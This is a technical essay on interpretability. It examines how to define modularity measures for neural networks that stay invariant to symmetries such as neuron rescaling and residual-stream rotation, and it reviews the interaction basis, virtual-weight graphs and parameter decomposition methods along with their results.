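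N-cut is correctly zero for separate subnetworks, but Newman's $Q$ is less reliable. For two separate subnetworks with equal total edge weight, $Q$ is 0.5. If we multiply every edge weight in one of them by nine, that subnetwork has 90% of the total weight, and $Q$ falls to $1 - 0.9^2 - 0.1^2 = 0.18$. This is below Newman's guideline of 0.3, although the two parts are still unconnected. $Q$ therefore violates monotonicity, which requires that strengthening edges inside groups never lowers the score. *A Statistical Density-Based Analysis of Graph Clustering Algorithm Performance* (2019) notes that van Laarhoven and Marchiori proved that $Q$ fails this axiom and one other.

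A modularity measure should be stable because some networks have only approximate symmetries. Moderately rescaling a GELU neuron changes the function fairly little, but a measure that respects only exact symmetries could still depend heavily on that neuron's scale. This would be odd, since the scale is arbitrary in a ReLU network and GELU has nearly the same shape as ReLU.

Bushnaq and colleagues measure how close a change comes to being a symmetry by its behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the original and altered networks on the training data. They count a change as preserving the function if this loss is below some cutoff $\epsilon$, so the choice of cutoff affects which changes qualify. If the loss is $0.01w^2 + w^4$ in one weight $w$, a cutoff of 0.01 lets $w$ vary by about 0.31 either way, almost as much as it could without the first term. With a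 cutoff of $10^{-8}$, the first term reduces the allowed variation from 0.01 to 0.001. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the choice of cutoff as an open problem, and suggest using the variation between training runs when comparing such runs.

### Measuring information instead of weights

A graph of weights fails the requirement about computation because it leaves out biases. Giving $h_2$ in the six-node network a bias of −100 keeps it off for all inputs of ordinary size but doesn't change the graph. The 2022 post therefore proposes measuring how much information units send each other.

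The natural starting point is mutual information, which is the number of bits that two variables $B$ and $C$ have in common:

$$I(B{:}C) = \sum_{b,c} P(b,c)\,\log_2\frac{P(b,c)}{P(b)\,P(c)}.$$

If $C$ responds only to whether $B$ is positive, they share 1 bit when $B$ is positive for half of the inputs and 0.47 bits when it is positive for nine inputs in ten. This difference depends on the inputs, so it cannot be computed from the weights alone.

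Two units can share information even when neither passes any to the other. The post gives the example of a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in an image. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts are correlated even if separate modules compute them. Subtracting the information that both units share with the input does not solve this problem, because every activation in a network is a deterministic function of the input. The subtraction therefore always leaves zero, even when one unit directly uses another's result.

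The post's solution is to intervene. We run the network on the data and record how often $B$ takes each value. We then run it again, setting $B$ to values drawn from that distribution regardless of the input, and record $C$. A natural way to write the information sent is

$$\sum_{b,c} P(b)\,P(c \mid do(b))\,\log_2\frac{P(c \mid do(b))}{\tilde P(c)},$$

where $do(b)$ means that we set $B$ to $b$, and $\tilde P(c)$ is the average of $P(c \mid do(b))$ over the values of $B$. Ducks and shadows now cause no trouble, because changing the duck count does not affect the shadow count.

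To get from pairs of units to a modularity score, the post suggests dividing the units into two parts in many different ways and measuring the information exchanged between the parts each time. The modules are the two parts that exchange the least, with some correction for very small parts. The score is the average exchange over all divisions divided by this minimum, so a higher score means more modular. It is 1 if the exchange is the same for every division, and it grows without limit as the minimum approaches zero.

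The proposal also does well on invariance. Rescaling a neuron does not change the information it sends, provided that the buckets used to sort its activations are rescaled too. If the units are subspaces, any invertible change of coordinates within each one preserves the exact quantity of information. However, this quantity is hard to estimate, since ten buckets per coordinate divide a ten-dimensional subspace into ten billion cells.

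The formula can also miss influence. Suppose the input $A$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, $B$ copies $A$, and $C$ is 1 exactly when $A$ and $B$ differ. Without intervention, $C$ is always 0. If we set $B$ independently of $A$, $C$ is 1 half the time, whichever value we choose. The formula therefore gives zero bits, although changing $B$ changes $C$ for every input.

*Quantifying causal influences* (2012), by Janzing and colleagues, avoids this problem. Its method cuts the connection from $B$ to $C$, feeds $C$ an independent draw from the usual values of $B$, and measures how much the joint distribution of all the variables changes. Here the result is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues also began with a list of postulates, and according to *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), they accept that a reasonable measure of causal influence might not satisfy them. The same caution applies to the 2022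 proposal, which had been tested only on a coin-toss thought experiment when the post appeared.

### Groups that are too small or too large

The declared symmetry group must be large enough that arbitrary features of the weights don't affect the score, but small enough that the measure can still distinguish between networks. N-cut fails the first requirement because rescaling the weights changes it.

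The construction that made an attention head's value matrix look modular works for any linear map $y = Wx$ whose input and output bases can both be chosen freely. If $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ is its singular value decomposition, then $\Sigma$ maps the input coordinates $V^\top x$ to the output coordinates $U^\top y$. Since $\Sigma$ is zero off its diagonal, each input coordinate affects at most one output coordinate, so every such map looks perfectly modular in these coordinates.

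For example, both weight matrices of the six-node network had 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. In the new coordinates, such a matrix multiplies the sum of the two inputs by 1.5 and their difference by 0.5, so the two don't interact. A deep network without nonlinearities also separates into non-interacting parts if every layer's coordinates can be chosen freely, because the whole network is one linear map.

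How much of the matrix survives depends on which ends are free and which changes we allow.

| Free coordinates | What an invariant measure can still depend on |
|---|---|
| Both ends, any invertible map | The rank of $W$ |
| Both ends, rotations only | The singular values of $W$ |
| Output end, any invertible map | Which inputs $W$ sends to zero |
| Output end, rotations only | The inner products between the columns of $W$ |
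| Neither end | All of $W$ |

Modularity becomes meaningful again if we fix the inputs and allow only rotations of the outputs. The columns $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ have an inner product of 1. No rotation of the outputs can make them orthogonal, so none can separate the two inputs.

Real networks limit the choice of basis through their fixed inputs and outputs, their elementwise nonlinearities and, in transformers, the single rotation that all layers share. One rotation can diagonalize two symmetric matrices only if they commute, so a division into modules that suits every layer is evidence of structure in a way that a division of one matrix is not.

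A measure that is invariant to two groups of transformations is also invariant to any combination of them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that a measure invariant to both rotations and the rescaling of individual coordinates is invariant to every invertible linear map. This is because, by the singular value decomposition, any such map is a rotation, then a rescaling, then another rotation. A researcher who declares two modest symmetries for the same space may therefore be declaring a much larger group than intended.

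### A parallel dispute over similarity measures

Kornblith and colleagues studied how to compare the activations of different networks. Researchers have disagreed for years about which group of transformations such a comparison should be invariant to. The data are two matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Earlier work used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which is invariant to every invertible linear map. The argument for this invariance was that the next layer's weights can undo any such map.

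Kornblith and colleagues prove that the group of invertible linear maps is too large when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. If the rows of $X$ and of $Y$ are each linearly independent, some invertible matrix turns $X$ into $Y$. Every measure invariant to these maps must then rate the two as equally similar to any third network. They add that training is not invariant to all invertible maps. Gradient descent learns first along high-variance directions, and networks trained from different random starts develop similar ones.

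They recommend centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is invariant only to rotations and to one overall scale. For activations with the mean of each column removed, its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

*Not all solutions are created equal* gives another reason to choose the smaller group, because it shows that two networks with the same outputs can differ in how robust they are to noise in their weights. In two-layer linear networks, the same function allows almost any arrangement of the hidden activations, and the paper includes one in which they trace the outline of an elephant. Networks that are robust to weight noise have far less freedom, and the similarities between their hidden activations must reflect the task.

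Others think that CKA ignores too much. Khosla and Williams (2023), who study how single neurons respond to stimuli, argue in *Soft Matching Distance* for measures that change under rotation but not under permutation, because very different sets of neurons can produce the same overall geometry. *Geometric Stability* (2026) also proposes a measure designed to be sensitive to rotation. Godfrey and colleagues derive the symmetry group from the architecture. For ReLU layers, they build versions of CKA and of a related distance that are invariant to permutations and positive rescalings.

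Rotation-invariant measures can also depend on properties that seem irrelevant. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), two networks with the same set of feature axes can score very differently on a measure related to CKA if one has more copies of some axes. The near-copies of neurons that dropout creates cause a similar problem for modularity scores.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that a measure's invariances implicitly determine which predictors can use the representation, and this is the most useful way to think about the disagreement. For modularity, the relevant predictors are the network's own later layers. They cannot detect an invertible change inside an attention head's value space if the output matrix undoes it. The objections to CCA therefore give little reason for a modularity score to keep the value-space scale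 that CCA discards, even if that scale carries information about training.

Choosing the symmetry group for a modularity measure still leaves open which data to use. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) compared 27 representations of speech with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages. Three similarity measures ranked the representations almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, although they agreed less once the untrained controls were left out. Across random sets of five English vowel categories, the gap between trained models and simple acoustic features differed by 0.146 on average from one set to another, while the gap itself was only 0.055. These numbers are specific to vowels, but any modularity measure that uses data also requires a choice of inputs, and invariance requirements don't determine which inputs to use.

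### Same function, different mechanism

Treating every function-preserving change as a symmetry would avoid the need to choose a group, but it would also make the score depend only on the function. A modular network would then have to score the same as an entangled one with the same outputs.

A small example shows why this is a mistake. Two networks each have two inputs, four hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs, and both copy their inputs to their outputs. The hidden neurons of the first are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$. It recovers $x_1$ by subtracting the second neuron from the first, and $x_2$ by subtracting the fourth from the third. The second network instead uses the scaled sum $s = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and difference $t = (x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ of the inputs. Its hidden neurons are $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$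 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$, and it computes $x_1 = (s+t)/\sqrt2$ and $x_2 = (s-t)/\sqrt2$.

The first network consists of two separate parts, so its best two-way n-cut is 0. In the second, every hidden neuron connects to both inputs and both outputs with weights of size 0.71, and the best n-cut is 1. Scale does not explain the difference, because every hidden neuron in both networks has incoming and outgoing weight vectors of length 1. The sum of squared weights is 8 in both networks, so weight decay penalizes them equally.

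The two networks behave differently if we switch off the first two hidden neurons. The first network loses $x_1$ but still copies $x_2$ perfectly. The second outputs $(x_1-x_2)/2$ and $(x_2-x_1)/2$, so both outputs are wrong. Someone who wants to study or repair one part of a network without disturbing the rest needs a measure that distinguishes these two cases.

This suggests testing whether a change belongs in the group by checking that every intervention on the old network's activations has a counterpart in the new network. Rescaling passes because setting a neuron to $v$ corresponds to setting its rescaled version to $cv$. Rotating the stream passes for the same reason. Replacing the first copying network with the second fails because $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ is not a linear function of the four old activations, and no change of coordinates connects the two hidden layers.

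In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) report a larger case, using networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. Each network draws one picture, and each hidden neuron can be displayed as an image. One network, from the open-ended evolution experiment Picbreeder, drew a skull, and they trained another by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The evolved network kept independent aspects of the picture largely separate. The trained network split single concepts into several pieces and mixed unrelated ones, and varying its weights was much less likely to change only one aspect at a time than varying the evolved network's weights.

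The comparison used tiny networks, so it does not establish that large models are similarly disordered, but it does confirm that networks with identical outputs can have different mechanisms. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) distinguishes two groups of transformations, a large one that preserves observed outputs and a smaller one that also preserves the effects of interventions. Modularity must be defined relative to the smaller group.

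One can still define a property of the function alone, such as the best score of any network that computes it. For copying two numbers, that score is perfect. But it describes the task, so an interpretability researcher can't use it to tell which of the two networks training produced.

### Three routes to invariance

Once we specify a group of transformations, we can make a measure invariant under it by scoring a normal form, taking the best score over the whole group, or using only quantities that the group leaves unchanged.

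A normal form takes little compute to find, but different conventions can give different groups, as in the ReLU examples. It may also leave part of the symmetry in place. In the two-layer linear networks of *Not all solutions are created equal*, choosing the smallest weights removes all stretching of the hidden space but leaves its rotation free. One could then align the axes with the principal directions of the activations, which is roughly the first step in constructing the interaction basis of Bushnaq and colleagues.

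Such alignment is unstable when two directions have nearly equal variance. The covariance matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

are almost identical, but their principal axes differ by 45 degrees. In the two-signal example, a turn of that size moved the n-cut from 0 to 1. With exactly equal variances, the axes are not defined at all. A measure built on principal axes therefore has to keep nearly tied directions together if it is to be stable.

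The best score over the group is

$$\hat M(\theta) = \inf_{g \in G} M^*(g\theta),$$

where the infimum is the lowest value that the scores reach or approach. It is invariant because starting from $h\theta$ instead of $\theta$ only changes the order in which we visit the same set of networks. Similarity research already uses this idea. As *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) explains, Procrustes analysis compares two sets of activations after finding the rotation that aligns them best, and soft matching does the same with a relaxed form of permutation.

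This works for rotations because they form a compact group, meaning that their matrices have bounded entries and any limit of rotations is a rotation. A continuous score therefore reaches its minimum at some rotation. For the two-signal network, the search finds the original axes and an n-cut of 0 whatever rotation we start from. The search is hard in practice because the rotation of a large stream has many free angles and no formula is known for the rotation that minimizes n-cut. The search can also find good divisions by chance, so researchers would have to search the baseline networks equally thoroughly.

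The method fails for rescalings because the scale factors have no upper limit. As they grow, the n-cut of the layer split in the six-node network approaches 0. The same construction works in any ReLU network that has a hidden layer with at least two connected neurons. One module contains the earlier layers and the neurons that are scaled up, and the other contains the later layers and the neurons that are scaled down. The best score over all rescalings is then 0 for practically every network, which violates the requirement that some networks score badly. The invertible maps inside attention heads are also unbounded, so the method may fail for them too.

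The two routes can be combined. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, notes that if we first normalize each neuron's activations, a Procrustes comparison restricted to permutations is invariant to the whole ReLU group. The normal form removes the unbounded scales, so the search only has to cover the finite set of permutations.

Quantities that are invariant by construction don't require a search over bases. The inner products between activation vectors determine the activations up to a rotation, so computing a score from them discards only the choice of axes. When Karasan replaced the shuffled reference with two scores of this kind, rotating the model changed the scores by less than $10^{-7}$, and they separated the two types of text about as well as before.

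For a modularity graph, inner products between inputs are not enough, because they do not say which units interact. Virtual weights do. Combining them with the standard deviations used earlier for ReLU layers gives an edge from neuron $a$, with output vector $w_a$, to a later neuron $b$, with input vector $r_b$, of weight

$$|r_b \cdot w_a|\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_b},$$

which does not change when the stream rotates or when either neuron is rescaled. For attention heads, the products $W_O W_V$ and $W_Q^\top W_K$ play the same role. The price is that the stream and the heads' internal coordinates no longer appear as nodes, so the MLP neurons have to serve as the units.

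## Measures built to be basis-invariant, and how they performed

A researcher who doubts that MLP neurons are the right units needs nodes that don't depend on the coordinates in which the network stores its activations. In their 2024 paper on degeneracy, which also described synchronized neurons, Bushnaq and colleagues derive such nodes from data and call them the interaction basis.

### Deriving the interaction basis

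Let $f(x)$ be a layer's activation vector on input $x$, and let $F_1, F_2, \dots$ be the network's outputs. Two matrices, averaged over $n$ inputs, describe the layer:

$$G = \frac1n\sum_x f f^\top, \qquad M = \frac1n\sum_x\sum_k \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial f}\left(\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial f}\right)^{\!\top}.$$

For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top G v$ is the mean squared activation along $v$, and $v^\top M v$ measures how strongly the outputs respond to a small push along $v$. The goal of the construction is to find coordinates in which both matrices are diagonal.

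1. Whiten the activations. Write $G = U^\top D U$ with $U$ orthogonal and $D$ diagonal, and set $\tilde f = D^{-1/2}Uf$. Every direction now has a mean square of 1, so $G$ has become the identity. Directions that the activations never use have a zero in $D$ and drop out.
2. Express the gradients in the new coordinates, which turns $M$ into $\tilde M = D^{1/2}UMU^\top D^{1/2}$.
3. Rotate to the eigenvectors of $\tilde M$. If $\tilde M = V^\top \Lambda V$, the rotated activations are $V\tilde f$. Rotation leaves the identity matrix alone, so this step does not undo the first.
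4. Rescale by the square roots of the eigenvalues, which gives $\hat f = \Lambda^{1/2}V\tilde f$. Directions that never affect the outputs have eigenvalue zero and drop out too.

In the final coordinates, $M$ is the identity and $G$ is $\Lambda$, so each coordinate's mean square equals its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue combines how much the activations vary along that coordinate with how much the outputs respond to changes in it.

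Bushnaq and colleagues choose the matrices based on the curvature of the behavioural loss. They assume that activations and gradients are independent and that different layers are roughly independent of each other, though they call both assumptions strong. The curvature then splits into an activation part and a gradient part for each layer, and the weights can change freely along directions with eigenvalue zero in either part.

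### Why the starting coordinates do not matter

Suppose we start from $Rf$ instead of $f$, where $R$ is any invertible matrix that the next layer's weights undo. The new whitened vector $\tilde f_R$ is a linear function of the old one, so $\tilde f_R = Q\tilde f$ for some matrix $Q$. Both vectors have the identity as their activation matrix, which requires $QQ^\top = I$. So $Q$ is orthogonal, and whitening has reduced an arbitrary invertible map to a rotation.

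The gradient matrix becomes $Q\tilde M Q^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues as $\tilde M$ and eigenvectors turned by $Q$. The rotation in step 3 is now $VQ^\top$, and

$$VQ^\top \tilde f_R = VQ^\top Q\tilde f = V\tilde f.$$

The final coordinates are the same, except that each axis may point the opposite way. The proof fails if two eigenvalues are equal, because any pair of perpendicular axes in the corresponding plane then diagonalizes $\tilde M$, and the construction does not determine which pair to use.

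Two independent signals $a$ and $b$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, show both cases. The network stores them in two stream coordinates after a 45-degree rotation, so $G$ is the identity and principal component analysis (PCA), which looks only at variance, cannot find them. If the later layers output $2a$ and $b$, then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 4 and 1 and eigenvectors along the two diagonals, which are exactly the directions of $a$ and $b$. If the outputs are $a$ and $b$ instead, $M$ is the identity and every rotation is equally valid. The two-signal stream used earlier, where all the weights were 1, is of this second kind. The interaction basis cannot recover its two modules.

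Signals with different variances can also tie. For independent signals, the eigenvalue is the variance times the squared effect, so a signal with variance 4 and effect 1 ties with one that has variance 1 and effect 2.

Correlated signals are a more serious problem, because the coordinates of $\hat f$ are always uncorrelated. Suppose $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.5 and the outputs are again $2a$ and $b$. The construction returns coordinates proportional to $a + 0.15b$ and $b - 0.61a$, although the network never mixes the two signals. If later layers are nonlinear, these mixtures will generally interact. Two separate modules that respond to related things, like the ducks and shadows of the 2022 proposal, could therefore look connected.

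The interaction basis also makes any purely linear network look perfectly modular, because constructing the basis involves a singular value decomposition of each transition between layers. Bushnaq and colleagues accept this because, by their count, linear transitions "do not cost anything". A measure built on the basis can therefore detect entanglement only where there are nonlinearities.

### The local version and its graph

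Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a variant that computes $M$ from the gradients of the next layer's features instead of the network's outputs. It is designed to make interactions between neighbouring layers sparse. The method starts at the output layer, where the coordinates are principal components, and works backwards. At each layer, it subtracts the mean activation and whitens before computing $M$. The invariance proof still applies. Ties in one layer do not affect $M$ in the layer before it, because $M$ sums squares over all the next layer's features, and rotating tied features among themselves leaves that sum unchanged.

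The two versions performed similarly in practice. On one small transformer, the original version needed 131 edges across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP to preserve accuracy, while the local version needed 133 and 82. The local version takes less compute.

Its features become the nodes of a graph. For the edges the team used integrated gradients. If $F_i$ is the function that computes feature $i$ from the previous layer's features, the influence of feature $j$ on input $x$ is

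$$A_{ij}(x) = \hat f_j(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z=\alpha \hat f(x)} d\alpha.$$

The integral averages the gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual activations. If $F = z_1z_2$, with $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 3$, each input gets an influence of 3, and the two add up to 6, the value of $F$. Multiplying each activation by its gradient at the endpoint would give 6 for each, a total of 12. The edge weight $E_{ij}$ is the root mean square of $A_{ij}$ over the data, so positive and negative influences don't cancel.

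LayerNorm needs special treatment because its divisor depends on and affects every feature. The team made the variance a separate node so that the rest of the normalization consists mostly of one-to-one connections.

To find modules, they replaced each edge $E_{ij}$ with $\log(E_{ij}/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest edge needed to maintain the network's accuracy, and searched for the grouping of nodes with the highest $Q$. They used the Leiden algorithm, a fast method that moves nodes between groups to raise $Q$ and then treats each group as a single node. The logarithm comes from a theoretical argument about why training might favour modular networks.

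### Modularity and degeneracy

A network is degenerate to the extent that its weights can vary without changing its behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues measure this with an effective parameter count,

$$N_{\text{eff}}(\epsilon) = 2\epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon),$$

where $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings whose behavioural loss is below $\epsilon$. If the loss is quadratic in $n$ of the weights and flat in the others, $V$ grows as $\epsilon^{n/2}$ and the count is $n$. Singular learning theory, a theory of idealized Bayesian learners, predicts that learning favours solutions with a low count.

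This number does not depend on arbitrary scales or axes. Rescaling a neuron or rotating the stream is a linear map on the weights, so it multiplies every volume by the same constant. That adds a constant to $\log V$, which the derivative removes.

Modularity matters here because free directions can interfere with each other. The loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ stays at zero along the $w_1$ and $w_2$ axes, but moving along one axis removes the freedom to move along the other, so the two directions provide only one degree of freedom. Free directions in modules that do not interact cannot interfere in this way, so their degrees of freedom add up in full. All else equal, separate modules should therefore have a lower effective parameter count than entangled ones.

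When one module sends a variable to another with weight $w$, its own free directions must now preserve that variable. Errors in the variable add to the loss in proportion to $w^2$, so the variable need only be accurate to within $\epsilon/w^2$ in mean square. A weak connection is a loose constraint, and the number of degrees of freedom it destroys is proportional to

$$\log\frac{w}{\sqrt\epsilon},$$

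or zero if $w$ is below $\sqrt\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, two connections of strength 0.1 cost as much as one of strength 1, whereas n-cut would give them a fifth of its weight. The proposed modules are the division that minimizes the sum of these logarithms over the connections between modules. The experiments used $Q$ as an approximation. They also replaced $\sqrt\epsilon$ with an edge size found by removing edges, so multiplying every edge by a constant makes no difference.

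The argument is explicitly heuristic. It holds the weights between modules fixed, although they may have free directions too, and it assumes that the constraints are independent. Low-loss networks might also be mostly non-modular, in which case there would be few modular networks for a preference for degeneracy to select. I would treat the logarithm as a reasoned default for edge weights, and the claim that training favours modules as a hypothesis.

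### Results on four kinds of network

The team compared the local interaction basis with principal components. To measure sparsity, they removed as many edges as possible, smallest first, while keeping the network's performance above a threshold.

| Network | Design | Edges needed, compared with principal components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | One-layer transformer, 5 runs | Fewer across attention in 5 runs, across the MLP in 3 | Clear in one selected run |
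| CIFAR-10 | MLP with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, 5 runs | Fewer in every layer and run | A chain of features for animals against vehicles |
| Tinystories-1M | 8-layer language model, stream of 64 | Fewer in every attention and MLP layer | No evidence of modules |
| GPT2-small | 12-layer language model, stream of 768 | Slightly fewer in most MLP layers, with noisy results | No evidence of modules |

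The modular-addition network adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after division by 113. Earlier work had shown that such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, which gave the team a known answer to compare with. The basis was better than principal components at leaving out directions that later layers ignore. Across the five runs, the team counted 3 apparently irrelevant features among the first 25 after the attention layer, against 14 for principal components. But the basis's features were not consistently purer. Compared with principal components, it had as many features that were at least 90% one frequency in three runs, fewer in one, and more in one (13 against 5).

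Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues tuned a parameter that controls how many groups the search returns, and the groups matched the frequencies well in the run they chose to show. The match was less clear in other runs, and they conclude that the module search does not work reliably even in this case.

The CIFAR-10 result is stronger. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original 47% to 48%. In each layer, the basis isolated one direction that separates animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several. Setting that direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This change gives the network part of the answer, so some gain is unsurprising, but the gain does confirm that the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

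On GPT2-small, the team could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, which they describe as a relatively large increase. A token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the first four features they examined in the middle of the network. Most of the other features had no clear meaning, and principal components looked much the same. Limited data may have contributed, because the gradients for GPT2-small came from only 500 sequences, compared with 50,000 for Tinystories-1M. The team doubted that more data would help enough, since even a gain like the one seen on Tinystories-1M would not have made the graph readable.

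Their explanation is superposition, since no basis can give each feature its own axis when features outnumber dimensions. They also found, subjectively, that features were more interpretable when they came from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to describe activations as combinations of a few directions from a much larger set. The superposition explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it against alternatives, such as the basis's inability to separate correlated or equally important signals.

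### A graph of virtual weights

A graph of virtual weights can be built without searching for a basis. In its simplest form, the edge weight between a neuron with output vector $w_a$ and a later neuron with input vector $r_b$ is $|r_b\cdot w_a|$. If the residual stream $x$ changes to $Mx$ for any invertible $M$, the output vector becomes $Mw_a$ and the input vector becomes $(M^{-1})^\top r_b$, so their product stays the same. In LayerNorm models, we first subtract the mean from each output vector, because the mean has no effect on the model but can change the products.

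The graph leaves out a good deal:

- Attention carries a neuron's output to other tokens. For one head, the corresponding edge is $|r_b^\top W_OW_V w_a|$, but it doesn't show how often the head attends to the relevant token.
- Normalization divides the stream by its overall size, so the same product has half the effect in a layer where the stream is twice as large.
- Indirect paths can cancel a direct one. If $a$ writes a signal, $c$ reads it and writes its negative, and $b$ then reads the same direction, $b$ receives nothing from $a$ despite a large virtual weight.
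- Neuron scale remains arbitrary in ReLU networks, unless we correct for it with the standard deviations of the activations.

Small accidental overlaps are a further difficulty. GPT2-small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer but only 768 stream dimensions, so their vectors cannot all be orthogonal. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an absolute cosine of about 0.03. A neuron's input vector might be perfectly aligned with the output vector of one earlier neuron and random with respect to the other 3,071 in that layer. If all the vectors have length 1, the accidental overlaps add up to about 88, so the one real connection is about 1% of the neuron's edge weight from that layer. Squaring the virtual weights raises its share to about 20%. N-cut on absolute virtual weights could therefore show almost no modularity in a network whose intended connections are very sparse.

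### Splitting the stream into subspaces

Another basis-free approach divides the stream into perpendicular subspaces so that each neuron reads from and writes to only one of them. If the split is exact, every virtual weight between neurons in different subspaces is zero.

For approximate splits, a natural score is the share of a neuron's vector that lies inside its module's subspace. If $P_i$ projects onto subspace $i$, the share of $w$ inside it is $\lVert P_iw\rVert^2/\lVert w\rVert^2$. Rotating the basis or rescaling the neuron doesn't change this ratio. With $k$ subspaces of equal dimension, a random vector has an average share of $1/k$ in each, so $1/k$ can serve as a baseline, although a search over subspaces will beat it somewhat by chance.

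*Transformers learn factored representations* reports some evidence that transformers trained to predict the next token represent separate factors of their data in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream. If each of ten factors needs two dimensions, separate subspaces take 20 dimensions, while a representation of all their combinations takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The factored representation loses no information if the factors are conditionally independent, but otherwise it makes predictions less accurate.

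*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) learns subspaces from activations and proposes them as units for circuit analysis. One could then use the weights to find which subspaces each attention head reads from and writes to. The resulting graph would not depend on the input, but the paper leaves building it to future work.

Superposition makes an exact split into perpendicular subspaces unlikely. For example, a network might store three rarely active signals in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to each other. At most two perpendicular lines fit in the plane, so at least two of the signals must share a module even if the network never uses them together. If one line runs along the first signal, the other two signals each have only 75% of their squared length on the second line. A large model has far more dimensions, but if its features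 outnumber them, features from different modules will overlap in the same way. RMSNorm also links the modules, though more weakly, because its divisor depends on all the subspaces.

### Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them to process each input. There can be more components than dimensions, so superposition is not an obstacle in principle. The method also changes what counts as a module, from a part that interacts weakly with other parts to one that the network can do without on most inputs.

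Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It trains the components to meet three conditions:

- They sum to the original weights.
- The few components with the largest estimated effect on an input reproduce the network's output on that input.
- Each component is simple, which the method encourages by penalizing the singular values of its matrices.

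APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, including one whose mechanisms spanned several layers. But each component is as large as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on the settings.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the method's compute by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, $W \approx \sum_c u_cv_c^\top$. Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. A small trained network estimates the piece's causal importance $g_c(x)$ on each input, from 0 (the piece can be removed without changing the output) to 1 (the piece is essential). Training multiplies every piece by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1, requires the output to stay the same, and penalizes high importances.

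Removing pieces in random combinations guards against overlooking pieces whose effects cancel. If two pieces have opposite effects, removing both is harmless but removing only one does damage, so the method must count both as important.

In the rotated two-signal stream, the split that needs the fewest active components consists of the output vectors of $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the matching input vectors of $b_1$ and $b_2$, whatever the angle of rotation. When only the first signal is active, this split needs one writing component and one reading component, while a split along the stream's coordinates would need two of each. The interaction basis could not separate the two signals because they have equal effects, but parameter decomposition can if they are sometimes active separately.

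The loss functions determine which symmetries these methods respect. Rotating the residual stream rotates the components' vectors but preserves singular values and squared errors, so the rotated network has the rotated decomposition. Rescaling a neuron changes singular values, and therefore APD's simplicity penalty. A rank-one component stays rank one and keeps the same importance, so rescaling affects stochastic decomposition only by changing how any remaining error in the sum of the components is weighted.

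| Change to the network | APD | Rank-one methods |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the stream | Respected | Respected |
| Rescaling of a ReLU neuron | Not respected | Respected if the pieces sum exactly to the weights |
| Invertible map of a head's value space | Respected only for rotations | Respected if the pieces sum exactly to the weights |
| Mixing of synchronized neurons | Not in general | Not in general |
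| Moving a computation across layers | Not respected | Not respected |

Synchronized neurons are an exception because removing a piece can stop them from firing together, and mixing them is then no longer harmless. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that a matrix's rank depends on how the network divides its computation into layers. The table describes the losses. An optimizer that treats each coordinate separately could still reach different solutions when started from two equivalent networks.

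*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the rank-one approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage, and penalizes pieces that are important on many inputs. It split 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 (2.1%) at each token position. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads, so a graph with one node per head would have split them.

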